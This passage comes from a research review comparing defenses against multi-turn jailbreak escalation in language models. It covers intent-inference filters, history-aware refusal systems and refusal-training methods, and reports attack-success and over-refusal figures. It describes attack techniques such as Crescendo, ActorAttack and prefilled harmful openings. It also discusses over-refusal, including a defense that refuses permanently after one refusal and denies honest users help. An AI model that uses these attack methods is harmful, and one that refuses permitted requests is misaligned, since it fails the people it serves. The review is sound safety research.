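BIID also never passes the stated intent to the chat model. It is a pair of filters that write down an intent before deciding, so its success doesn't show that a stated intent changes how a model answers. It also doesn't show that writing the intent helps the filters, because Tong and colleagues didn't test a version that decides without stating one. They didn't test the forward or backward step alone either. They credit part of the effect to the demand for an explicit decision, which could be important because in experiments on refusal training, an assessment that didn't commit the model to a decision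 restored little refusal.

The closest comparison to BIID is SelfDefense, one of the seven other defenses, which checks whether the reply is harmful but doesn't infer the user's intent. On Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time against SelfDefense, ten times the rate against BIID. But BIID also checks the request, and that extra check could account for the difference.

BIID can refuse a harmless message at either of two points, but how often it does so is unknown. Tong and colleagues measured its drawbacks only with AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness in which few requests look harmful.

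### Tracking risk over several turns

*THRD*, the defense by Ma and colleagues that refuses everything after its first refusal, does use the history. It has four components:

- The *turn-level risk assessor* scores the latest request from 1 to 5.
- The *historical context analyzer* reads the conversation, infers the user's intent and judges the conversation safe or unsafe. It looks for set-ups such as role-play, increasingly sensitive subjects and earlier turns that form steps towards something harmful.
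- The *response evaluator* judges whether a reply could help someone cause harm, even if the reply breaks no rule. It runs only in riskier situations and after the user has received the reply, so its judgment affects the next turn.
- The *decision module* combines these results into a score:

*F*ₜ = *R*ₜ + (1 − (*R*ₜ − 1)/4) · √(*αH*² + *βA*²)

Here *R*ₜ is the risk of the latest request. *H* is a fixed positive number if the analyzer labeled the conversation unsafe at the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. *A* works the same way for the previous reply, and *α* and *β* are weights. If the score hasn't fallen over three turns in a row, the module adds a penalty. The module allows a normal answer up to a score of 2, requires a cautious answer up to 3.5 and refuses above that.

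Suppose the square root comes to 2 when the analyzer raises an alarm. A request with a risk of 3 would get a cautious answer by itself, but the alarm raises its score to 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and the system refuses. A request with a risk of 1 rises to 3 and gets a cautious answer instead of a normal one. The history has less influence on riskier requests, and the system refuses a request with a risk of 4 or 5 whatever came before it.

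Ma and colleagues tested two automated escalation methods, X-Teaming and Tempest. The attack success rates below are for HarmBench goals, and the over-refusal figures come from XSTest.

| Model | X-Teaming, before and after | Tempest, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 4.0% | 84.3% → 2.1% | 9.6% → 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.7% → 1.6% | 84.7% → 0.6% | 16.0% → 18.8% |

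Most of the wrong refusals came from the risk assessor being too sensitive to an alarming word. XSTest uses single messages, so it can't reveal false alarms from the history analyzer or the response evaluator. The defense also takes about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, mostly because of the history analyzer.

Unlike Tong and colleagues, Ma and colleagues removed components one at a time and also tested the risk assessor without the other two. They ran these tests with X-Teaming on Llama.

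| Components feeding the decision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no defense) | 86.7% |
| Risk assessor | 33.3% |
| Risk assessor and response evaluator | 26.1% |
| History analyzer and response evaluator | 25.4% |
| Risk assessor and history analyzer | 17.1% |
| All three | 1.6% |

The risk assessor looks at one request at a time, and by itself it provided nearly two thirds of the total reduction in attack success rate. So these attacks can't work mainly because the model fails to piece together intent across turns. But adding the history analyzer lowered the rate by another 16 points, or by 24 when the response evaluator was also present. The earlier turns evidently contained useful evidence, which counts against the view that conversation adds little.

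The size of these differences is uncertain. Removing a component lowers the scores, so more attacks fall below the refusal threshold even if the remaining components separate attacks from harmless requests equally well. When Wei and colleagues chose a new threshold for each version of their own monitor, the differences between versions almost disappeared. Ma and colleagues don't report choosing new thresholds for this test.

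The analyzer's success also doesn't show that losing track of the user's intent was the problem. The analyzer checks for role-play and other set-ups as well as intent, so it could help by exposing a misleading frame. Shuffling the earlier turns before the analyzer read them raised the attack success rate only from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. But this test used the Tempest attack, which single-message defenses already blocked almost completely, so it could hardly have shown a large effect.

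### Lost intent or inherited framing?

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) provide the best evidence on whether stating the user's intent correctly is enough, in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*. They tested the two-step method of Zhang and colleagues against an attack that rewrites a harmful request until it works. They also trained models to infer intent accurately, then gave the trained models' statements of intent to the original models as extra context.

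| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, model states the intent itself | Effect of receiving a trained model's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | Stopped nearly all attacks |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | Stopped many attacks |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | Stopped few attacks |

GPT-4.1 mini refused once it had an accurate statement of the user's intent, so it seems to have failed mainly because it hadn't recognized that intent. Qwen mostly complied with the attacks even when it had an accurate statement, so failing to recognize intent was not its main problem.

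The comparison somewhat overstates how good the trained models' statements are. The attacker could adapt its wording to the two-step method, but Yeo and colleagues tested the borrowed statements on fixed messages that had worked against undefended models. These were also single messages, so the intent was hidden in the wording rather than spread over several turns.

The same study supports the prediction about inherited framing. When untrained models stated the user's intent, they often missed the hidden harm, and their replies then took on the tone of the attack. A mistaken statement of intent can also harm honest users. When someone asked how to "smash" an exam, one older defense took this to mean cheating. Training on both harmful and harmless examples made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse fewer harmless XSTest prompts.

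*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares short stretches of the user's message with short stretches of the reply and keeps the parts that are close in meaning, instead of asking a model to describe the intent. It then measures how strongly those parts trigger the model's internal refusal signal. On Llama 2 7B, many attacks scored no higher than harmless prompts when the whole text was measured, but most scored clearly higher when only those parts were measured.

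We would expect this if the surrounding text hides the harm from the model. However, some of the attacks surround the request with strings of odd characters, which can interfere with refusal without a misleading story. The method also raised the refusal rate for harmless questions that look harmful, from 15.8% to 34.0%.

The *THRD* results suggest that a model can read a misleading conversation without adopting its framing if it is told to look for signs of an attack. The reported delays vary with the model under attack, so the attacked model probably does the assessment itself. If so, the same Llama model that went along with most escalations could often recognize them when asked to analyze the conversation. GPT-5.2 did much worse when Shen and colleagues gave it full dialogues and asked whether the latest exchange was harmful. The wording of the question may therefore matter as much as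 the amount of history.

None of these studies tests the two predictions directly, but a small change to BIID would. An experimenter could run the forward step twice with the same instructions, once on the latest request and once on the whole conversation. If models can combine turns when asked, they should detect more attacks from the whole conversation. If the earlier turns mislead them, they should miss some attacks that they catch from the latest request alone. Running both versions on harmless conversations too would show whether any gain came from refusing more often. Testing whether a stated intent changes the answer would then require giving the statement to the chat model without telling it to refuse.

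### Honest users who explain themselves later

A statement of intent can also be wrong because the user hasn't yet explained their purpose. *Useless but Safe?* measured how well 14 models recover from such misunderstandings. Its 398 opening questions, such as how to impersonate a celebrity online for a marketing course, look harmful but have a harmless purpose. A simulated user then continued the conversation. For each question, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the user's purpose and counted how many the model provided.

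| What the user does | Share of the checklist provided, by model |
|---|---|
| Asks the question without explaining | 10.5–37.6% |
| Explains the purpose in the first message | 25.2–72.1% |
| Explains the purpose later in the conversation | 37.0–75.2% |
| Continues the conversation without explaining | 15.3–49.6% |

The models could provide much of the information but didn't until the user explained the purpose. For 13 of the 14 models, explaining the purpose later led to about as much information as explaining it at the start, or more, partly because the model had several replies to provide it. The bottom two rows are a fairer comparison because the conversations were equally long. Explaining the purpose raised a reply's checklist coverage by 16.4 points relative to the model's average, while challenging the refusal without adding information lowered it by 7.1 points.

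The explanations also made some models less safe. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose from 7.9% after the first turn to 12.2% by the end for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Longer conversations contain more replies that could be harmful, so the explanations don't account for all of this increase. Even without explanations, Qwen's average score for its worst reply rose from 1.5 to 3.3 on a five-point harmfulness scale, compared with a rise to 3.9 with them.

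An honest explanation and the misleading frame in an escalation both work by changing what the request seems to be. A defense that makes the model ignore such context would therefore also deny honest users help they should get.

BIID and *THRD* could both fail these users. If a student explains the marketing course in one message and repeats the question in the next, BIID's forward step judges the repeated question without the explanation. *THRD* can take the explanation into account if it has only answered cautiously so far, but once it has refused, it keeps refusing even if the student explains. Neither team tested its defense on conversations like this. Ma and colleagues do acknowledge that permanent refusal may be too strict for general use, and they suggest letting the system recover from it.

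## What multi-turn refusal training changes in the model

Multi-turn refusal training changes the chat model itself, unlike a classifier or a stated intent. Training methods differ in what they give the model, such as examples of refusals, a contrast between good and bad replies, or a habit of deciding before answering. If one method works much better than another on the same dialogues, the difference suggests what the model was missing.

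### Fine-tuning and preference training

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on complete dialogues with safe replies, which makes those replies more likely. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,680 such dialogues. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of ActorAttack fell from 58.5% to 19.5%, and that of Crescendo from 34% to 8%. But the model also refused more harmless prompts that look harmful. These wrong refusals rose from 6.8% to 27.2% on XSTest and from 13.7% to 57.3% on PHTest. Since it refused more than half of the PHTest prompts, the model may have learned mainly to avoid sensitive subjects.

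Preference training also shows the model what to avoid. Each example has one conversation and two possible replies, a safe one *s* and an unsafe one *u*. The most common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), lowers

loss = −log σ(*β* · [log(*p*(*s*)/*p*₀(*s*)) − log(*p*(*u*)/*p*₀(*u*))])

Here *p* is the probability of a reply under the current model, *p*₀ is its probability before training, *β* is a scale factor and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the safe reply becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. Li, Li and colleagues point out in *TRACE* that the loss can fall while other harmful replies stay as likely as before.

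*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added training examples from the middle of conversations, in a method called MUSE-D. An automated search tries many continuations of a dialogue and scores the risk of each turn as the share of continuations through it that end in a harmful answer. Where the risk is high, the model writes a safer version of its own reply, and DPO trains it to prefer that version to the original. On Qwen2.5 7B, ActorAttack succeeded 57% of the time before training, 38.5% after plain DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D. The team's own attack, which was stronger, succeeded 78.5%, 54.5% and 47.5% of the time in the same three conditions.

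In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) take two replies to the same message, continue the conversation from each to its end, and score the endings for safety and helpfulness. The model then learns to prefer the reply that led to the better ending, even if both replies looked harmless at the time. They argue that training only on the last turn generalizes poorly because harm builds up over a dialogue. On the small model Zephyr 7B, training cut the success rate of ActorAttack from 43.5% to 12.5%, although the training had used other attacks. The paper's figures for over-refusal conflict. A table shows fewer wrong refusals after training, but the text reports an increase of 5.62%.

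### Training on internal activity

*Circuit breakers*, the method that Microsoft's probe study examined, train the activations behind a harmful answer instead of the words of a refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used two collections of text. For harmful text, they lowered

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)),

where *h* is the model's current activation and *h*₀ is the activation of the original model on the same text. The loss reaches 0 once the two are perpendicular, so training turns the activations away from the ones that used to produce the harmful answer. For ordinary text and refusals, a second loss keeps *h* close to *h*₀.

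With models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the harmful requests from the training text and keep only the harmful answers. The model then learns to stop once it has begun a harmful answer, whatever led up to it. In one test, they wrote the first words of a harmful answer and let Llama 3 8B continue. The model gave a harmful answer 84.9% of the time before this training and 3.3% of the time after it.

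Circuit breakers stopped little escalation in the Microsoft study, although in principle they should, since the harmful answer at the end is the same kind of text they are trained on. After several turns, a probe classified the answers as harmless. A circuit breaker can act only on activations similar to those it learned from, so training it on answers from dialogues should help. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by adding parts of their method, X-Boundary, one at a time.

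| Training material | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | XSTest refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Harmful single exchanges | 63.0% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| Harmful dialogues added | 15.5% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 43.7% |
| Harmless answers on sensitive subjects added | 15.5% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% |
| Separation added | 17.5% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 15.0% |

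Training on multi-turn refusal dialogues made a large difference, which supports the view that models fail in conversations because their safety training included few conversations. The improvement against ActorAttack probably overstates the benefit, because the attack and the training dialogues have the same developers. But the success rate of Crescendo, which was developed separately, also fell by more than half.

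The method in the last row adds a loss that pushes the activations for refusals away from those for harmless answers on sensitive subjects. This undid much of the rise in over-refusal and reduced safety only slightly, so general reluctance to answer can't account for most of the protection in this experiment. On a Llama model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, circuit breaking lowered ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary lowered it to 34%.

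### The same dialogues for every method

These papers differ in their models, data and judges, so their results don't show which method is best. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues trained every method on the same data, half of it multi-turn attacks of five kinds and half harmless conversations of similar length and form. They measured safe rates on five sets of attacks, including one written by people, and over-refusal on XSTest and on XSB, a set of 340 harmless prompts.

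The table includes both versions of the paper's method, one that gets its reward from a simple rule and one that gets it from a judge model. It also includes SDGO, which rewards a model for acting on its own judgment of whether a request is harmful.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: average safe rate | Llama: human-written attacks | Llama: XSB refused | Qwen3 8B: average safe rate | Qwen3: human-written attacks | Qwen3: XSB refused |
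|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| SDGO | 60.6% | 39.1% | 30.9% | 47.9% | 33.0% | 15.9% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 45.3% | 33.2% | 85.7% | 61.5% | 40.9% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 47.1% | 36.5% | 84.8% | 70.9% | 53.5% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 75.9% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 59.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 52.0% | 50.3% | 64.6% | 27.4% | 49.1% |
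| ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 54.4% | 93.4% | 75.2% | 56.8% |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 50.0% | 87.6% | 63.1% | 42.6% |

ShallowDefend has the highest average on both models, but the ranking of the other methods changes completely between them. X-Boundary is the best of the rest on Llama and among the worst on Qwen, where it barely helped against human-written attacks. Some of the difference comes from tuning. Ma and colleagues found that DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary had no effect on Qwen with the settings that had worked on Llama, so they had to adjust each one. X-Boundary balances two losses, one of which depends on the size of the activations, and Qwen's are about 18 times larger. A low score may only mean that nobody has found the right settings.

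Giving credit to earlier turns helped less here than MUSE-D and MTSA reported. On Llama, both methods did about as well as plain DPO, and on Qwen they did about five points better on average. However, this comparison used a fixed set of attacks, whereas the original MTSA retrains the attacker along with the defender.

Every method that raised the safe rate also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, but over-refusal doesn't explain the differences in safe rate between methods. With X-Boundary, Qwen refused 49.1% of the XSB prompts and reached a safe rate of 64.6%, while with MUSE-D it refused 40.9% and reached 85.7%.

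The over-refusal probably stems from the harmless training conversations, which came from a large collection of ordinary chats. A model could therefore earn nearly full reward by refusing whenever a dangerous subject came up, and training rewarded it little for distinguishing an attacker from a journalist with the same questions. Adding more harmless dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly, while adding more harmful ones improved resistance to human-written attacks but made over-refusal much worse.

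The tests on human-written attacks are also less independent of the training than they look, because two of the five kinds of training attack come from the same research as the human-written test set. The rule version's 58.5% on Llama isn't clearly better than the 55.1% from plain fine-tuning, since each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

### Deciding before answering

ShallowDefend takes its name from *shallow alignment*, Qi and colleagues' 2024 finding that safety training mostly affects how a reply opens. This explains why Zou and colleagues could get harmful answers from an ordinary model by writing the opening themselves, and escalation may exploit the same weakness.

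Other researchers try to extend the effect of training deeper into the reply, while Ma and colleagues put something more useful than a refusal phrase at the start. Their system prompt tells the model to begin each reply with two lines. In the first, the model assesses the user's real intent and whether the answer could cause harm. In the second, it states a decision to comply or refuse. The rest of the reply has to be consistent with that decision. The version that uses a judge model also allows a third decision, to redirect the user to something safe.

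Training then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns from the ones that earn a reward. The user's messages follow a fixed script of up to seven turns, and the model writes the replies. Only the last turn earns a reward, and only its tokens count in training. The reward is 1 if the decision is "refuse" in a conversation built from a harmful goal or "comply" in a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The reward rule checks that a reply exists, but not what it says.

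The model makes 16 attempts at each conversation, and the training compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct refusals, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each refusal gets an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while the other attempts get −0.58 and become less likely. If the model complies in all 16, all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

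*TRACE* also concentrates on the start of a reply, by different means. Li, Li and colleagues compare the model with a copy whose refusal signal they have removed. If the original is much more likely to write a certain word, that word probably has to do with refusing. In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" will score higher than "I", although the model commits itself to a kind of reply earlier. They therefore pass part of each score backwards:

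*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *λ* · *G*ⱼ₊₁

Here *r*ⱼ is the score of word *j* and *λ* is the share it receives from the words that follow. Suppose "I" scores 0.6, "cannot" scores 1, later words score 0 and *λ* is 0.5. The total for "I" is then 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it gets more weight in training than "cannot". On Llama 3.1 8B, seven multi-turn attacks succeeded 27% of the time with *λ* at 0.5, but 44% when each word kept only its own score. With *λ* at 0.9, they succeeded 40% of the time, so spreading the credit too far also weakens the defense.

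Training on single messages can also make a model more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Li, Li and colleagues tried seven existing methods on the newer Qwen 3.6 27B. All seven raised the average success rate of multi-turn attacks from 47% to between 55% and 59%, while *TRACE* lowered it to 34%.

### Removing and overwriting the decision

Without any training, the format raised Llama's average safe rate from 59.9% to 66.3% with two possible decisions and to 60.5% with three. It raised Qwen's rate from 46.1% to about 71% with either version, and also more than doubled Qwen's refusals on XSB.

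Ma and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on Llama. Removing the decision line reduced safety the most. The model still assessed the user's intent and was trained on the same conversations with the same judge, but its safe rate fell on every test, and on human-written attacks it fell below the untrained model's. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety far less. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of how that change affected over-refusal.

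This suggests that a model gains little from describing an intent unless it also commits to a course of action. But a decision line could also help just by making training easier. The method learns only from groups of attempts with different results, and a choice between two words at the start produces such differences more readily than a whole reply does. A model can also learn from these dialogues without a decision line, as fine-tuning Llama on them that way brought it to 55.1% on the human-written attacks.

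Rewarding every turn instead of only the last reduced safety and gave the lowest over-refusal of any variant. Most early turns are harmless, so the model mostly learned to comply. This is consistent with the results of MUSE-D, because MUSE-D trains only on the early turns that turned out to be risky. The image-and-text method in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) also spreads its reward over the dialogue, but it first teaches the model to refuse, and it scores safety and helpfulness together.

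Another variant trained the model only on the assessment and decision, not on the reply. The model became more resistant to attack but over-refused somewhat more. Changing how the model decides was evidently enough to change its behavior.

To test whether the decision controls the reply, Ma and colleagues replaced the model's assessment and decision in the final turn of 104 attacks with ones they had written. When they wrote "refuse", even the untrained models refused every time. The whole escalation was still in context, so it hadn't removed the models' ability to refuse.

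When Ma and colleagues wrote "comply" as the model's decision, the untrained models usually gave harmful answers, but the trained ones mostly stayed safe. With the rule version on Llama, forcing this decision made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the decision is a point of control and that training also makes the reply itself more robust. The second claim weakens the first, because if a trained model still refuses after a line telling it to comply, something other than that line is producing the refusal. The line may matter more during training than afterwards.

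The protection is still fairly shallow. The researchers forced a "refuse" and then wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer after it. The untrained models lost most of their safety. The trained Llama lost it gradually, but the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained one. An ordinary user can't write the model's reply, though some developers can.

A further token-by-token comparison showed that training had changed the models' predictions most around the position where the decision normally appears. This is weak evidence because all the models scored the same text, an ordinary reply by the untrained model that contains no assessment or decision.

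### Judges that disagree

The safe rates above come from one judge, GPT-5 mini. Ma and colleagues also had five other judges score the replies, and across 3,738 dialogues the verdicts of any two judges were only moderately correlated. The next table gives the safe rates on Llama for one of the five sets of attacks, which is based on AdvBench, a list of harmful goals.

| Judge | Untrained | DPO | X-Boundary | ShallowDefend, rule |
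|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.5% | 61.6% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 85.0% | 74.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.8% | 69.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.6% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 65.3% | 50.8% | 36.8% | 98.4% |

X-Boundary is nearly perfect according to four judges and the worst method according to the other two, possibly because breaking a model's harmful activations can produce garbled text, which judges may score differently. DPO made the model safer according to GPT-5 mini but less safe according to the other five. On a second set of attacks, built from other harmful goals, DPO improved safety under all six judges, so the untrained model's scores in this table may be inaccurate. ShallowDefend's rule version does well under all six judges, which is better evidence for it than its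 lead under any single judge.

All of these judges scored attacks that followed a fixed script. A real attacker who met a refusal at the third turn would back up and try something else, but the script continues unchanged. Simhi and colleagues found that models tend to keep refusing once they have refused, so an early refusal could protect the final turn here even if the model were no better at judging that turn. Attacks that adapt are harder to stop. X-Teaming, one such attack, still succeeded 54% of the time on average over five models trained with *TRACE*, and 77% of the time on Qwen 3.5 9B.

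### Tests of leading models

ShallowDefend's two models each have only about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Companies publish some multi-turn results for leading models in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, though its replies on harm-reduction topics were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. Opus 5 failed less often than Opus 4.8 in a new set of multi-turn tests about elections. Claude Sonnet 5 did about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's safety tests, which included multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance that the company had updated to keep up with attackers.

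Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in multi-turn conversations. This means training had not yet produced all the improvement that the instructions could.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on de-identified conversations between real users and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 wrote a new final reply to each conversation, and an automated system labeled it. This shows how a model responds to a realistic history, but the history contains another model's replies, and the user can't react to the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated adversarial users. These tests are closer to a live attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used difficult conversations from real use because models had begun scoring too high on its older tests to show progress.

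These results show that companies now test conversations separately from single messages. They can't isolate the effect of dialogue training, because a company changes many things between models.

### Missing data, missing decisions or a misleading frame?

The results support the view that models mainly lack training on dialogues. Training on a fairly small number of them greatly improved several models, even against attacks that were not in the training. For example, the rule version of ShallowDefend raised Llama's safe rate from 59.8% to 96.6% on attacks from *MultiBreak*, which ShallowDefend's training did not include.

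But the data can't be the whole explanation, because the same dialogues raised Llama's average safe rate by less than one point with SDGO and by 33 points with the judge version of ShallowDefend. Someone who favors the data explanation could reply that the weaker methods learned less from the dialogues. That is plausible, because four methods went from useless to helpful on Qwen after a change of settings.

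The experiments with the decision line fit the idea that models recognize an attack but fail to act on it, because an assessment without a decision did little and a forced decision to refuse always worked. SDGO's failure on escalation suggests otherwise. It worked very well on disguised single messages, where models often recognized the harm and answered anyway, so it should have helped with escalation too if the same gap were the cause. The models may have misjudged the escalations, in which case acting on their judgment wouldn't make them safer, or SDGO may also have needed different settings.

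Removing the assessment weakened the defense relatively little, which counts somewhat against the view that escalation works through misleading framing. If that view were right, the assessment should matter most, because it restates the request in terms of what the answer could do, and Llama has no separate reasoning step in which it could have made the assessment silently. This result isn't decisive, because the training could have taught the model to recognize the misleading framing when it chooses between the two decisions. The weaker results on human-written attacks fit the framing view better, since people can invent set-ups that the training never covered.

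The same experiments give little support to the idea that escalation works through persona drift. Writing an assessment is the kind of orderly, well-defined task that keeps a model close to its assistant character, yet doing this alone barely protected Llama. However, none of these studies measured the model's position on the Assistant Axis before and after training, so training could still work partly by strengthening the assistant persona.

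Reading the assessments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Untrained models also write assessments when given ShallowDefend's prompt, and many attacks on these models still succeed. If the assessment in a successful attack correctly describes a harmful purpose, the model recognized the attack but complied anyway. If it describes a harmless purpose, such as an essay or a safety course, the earlier turns misled the model.
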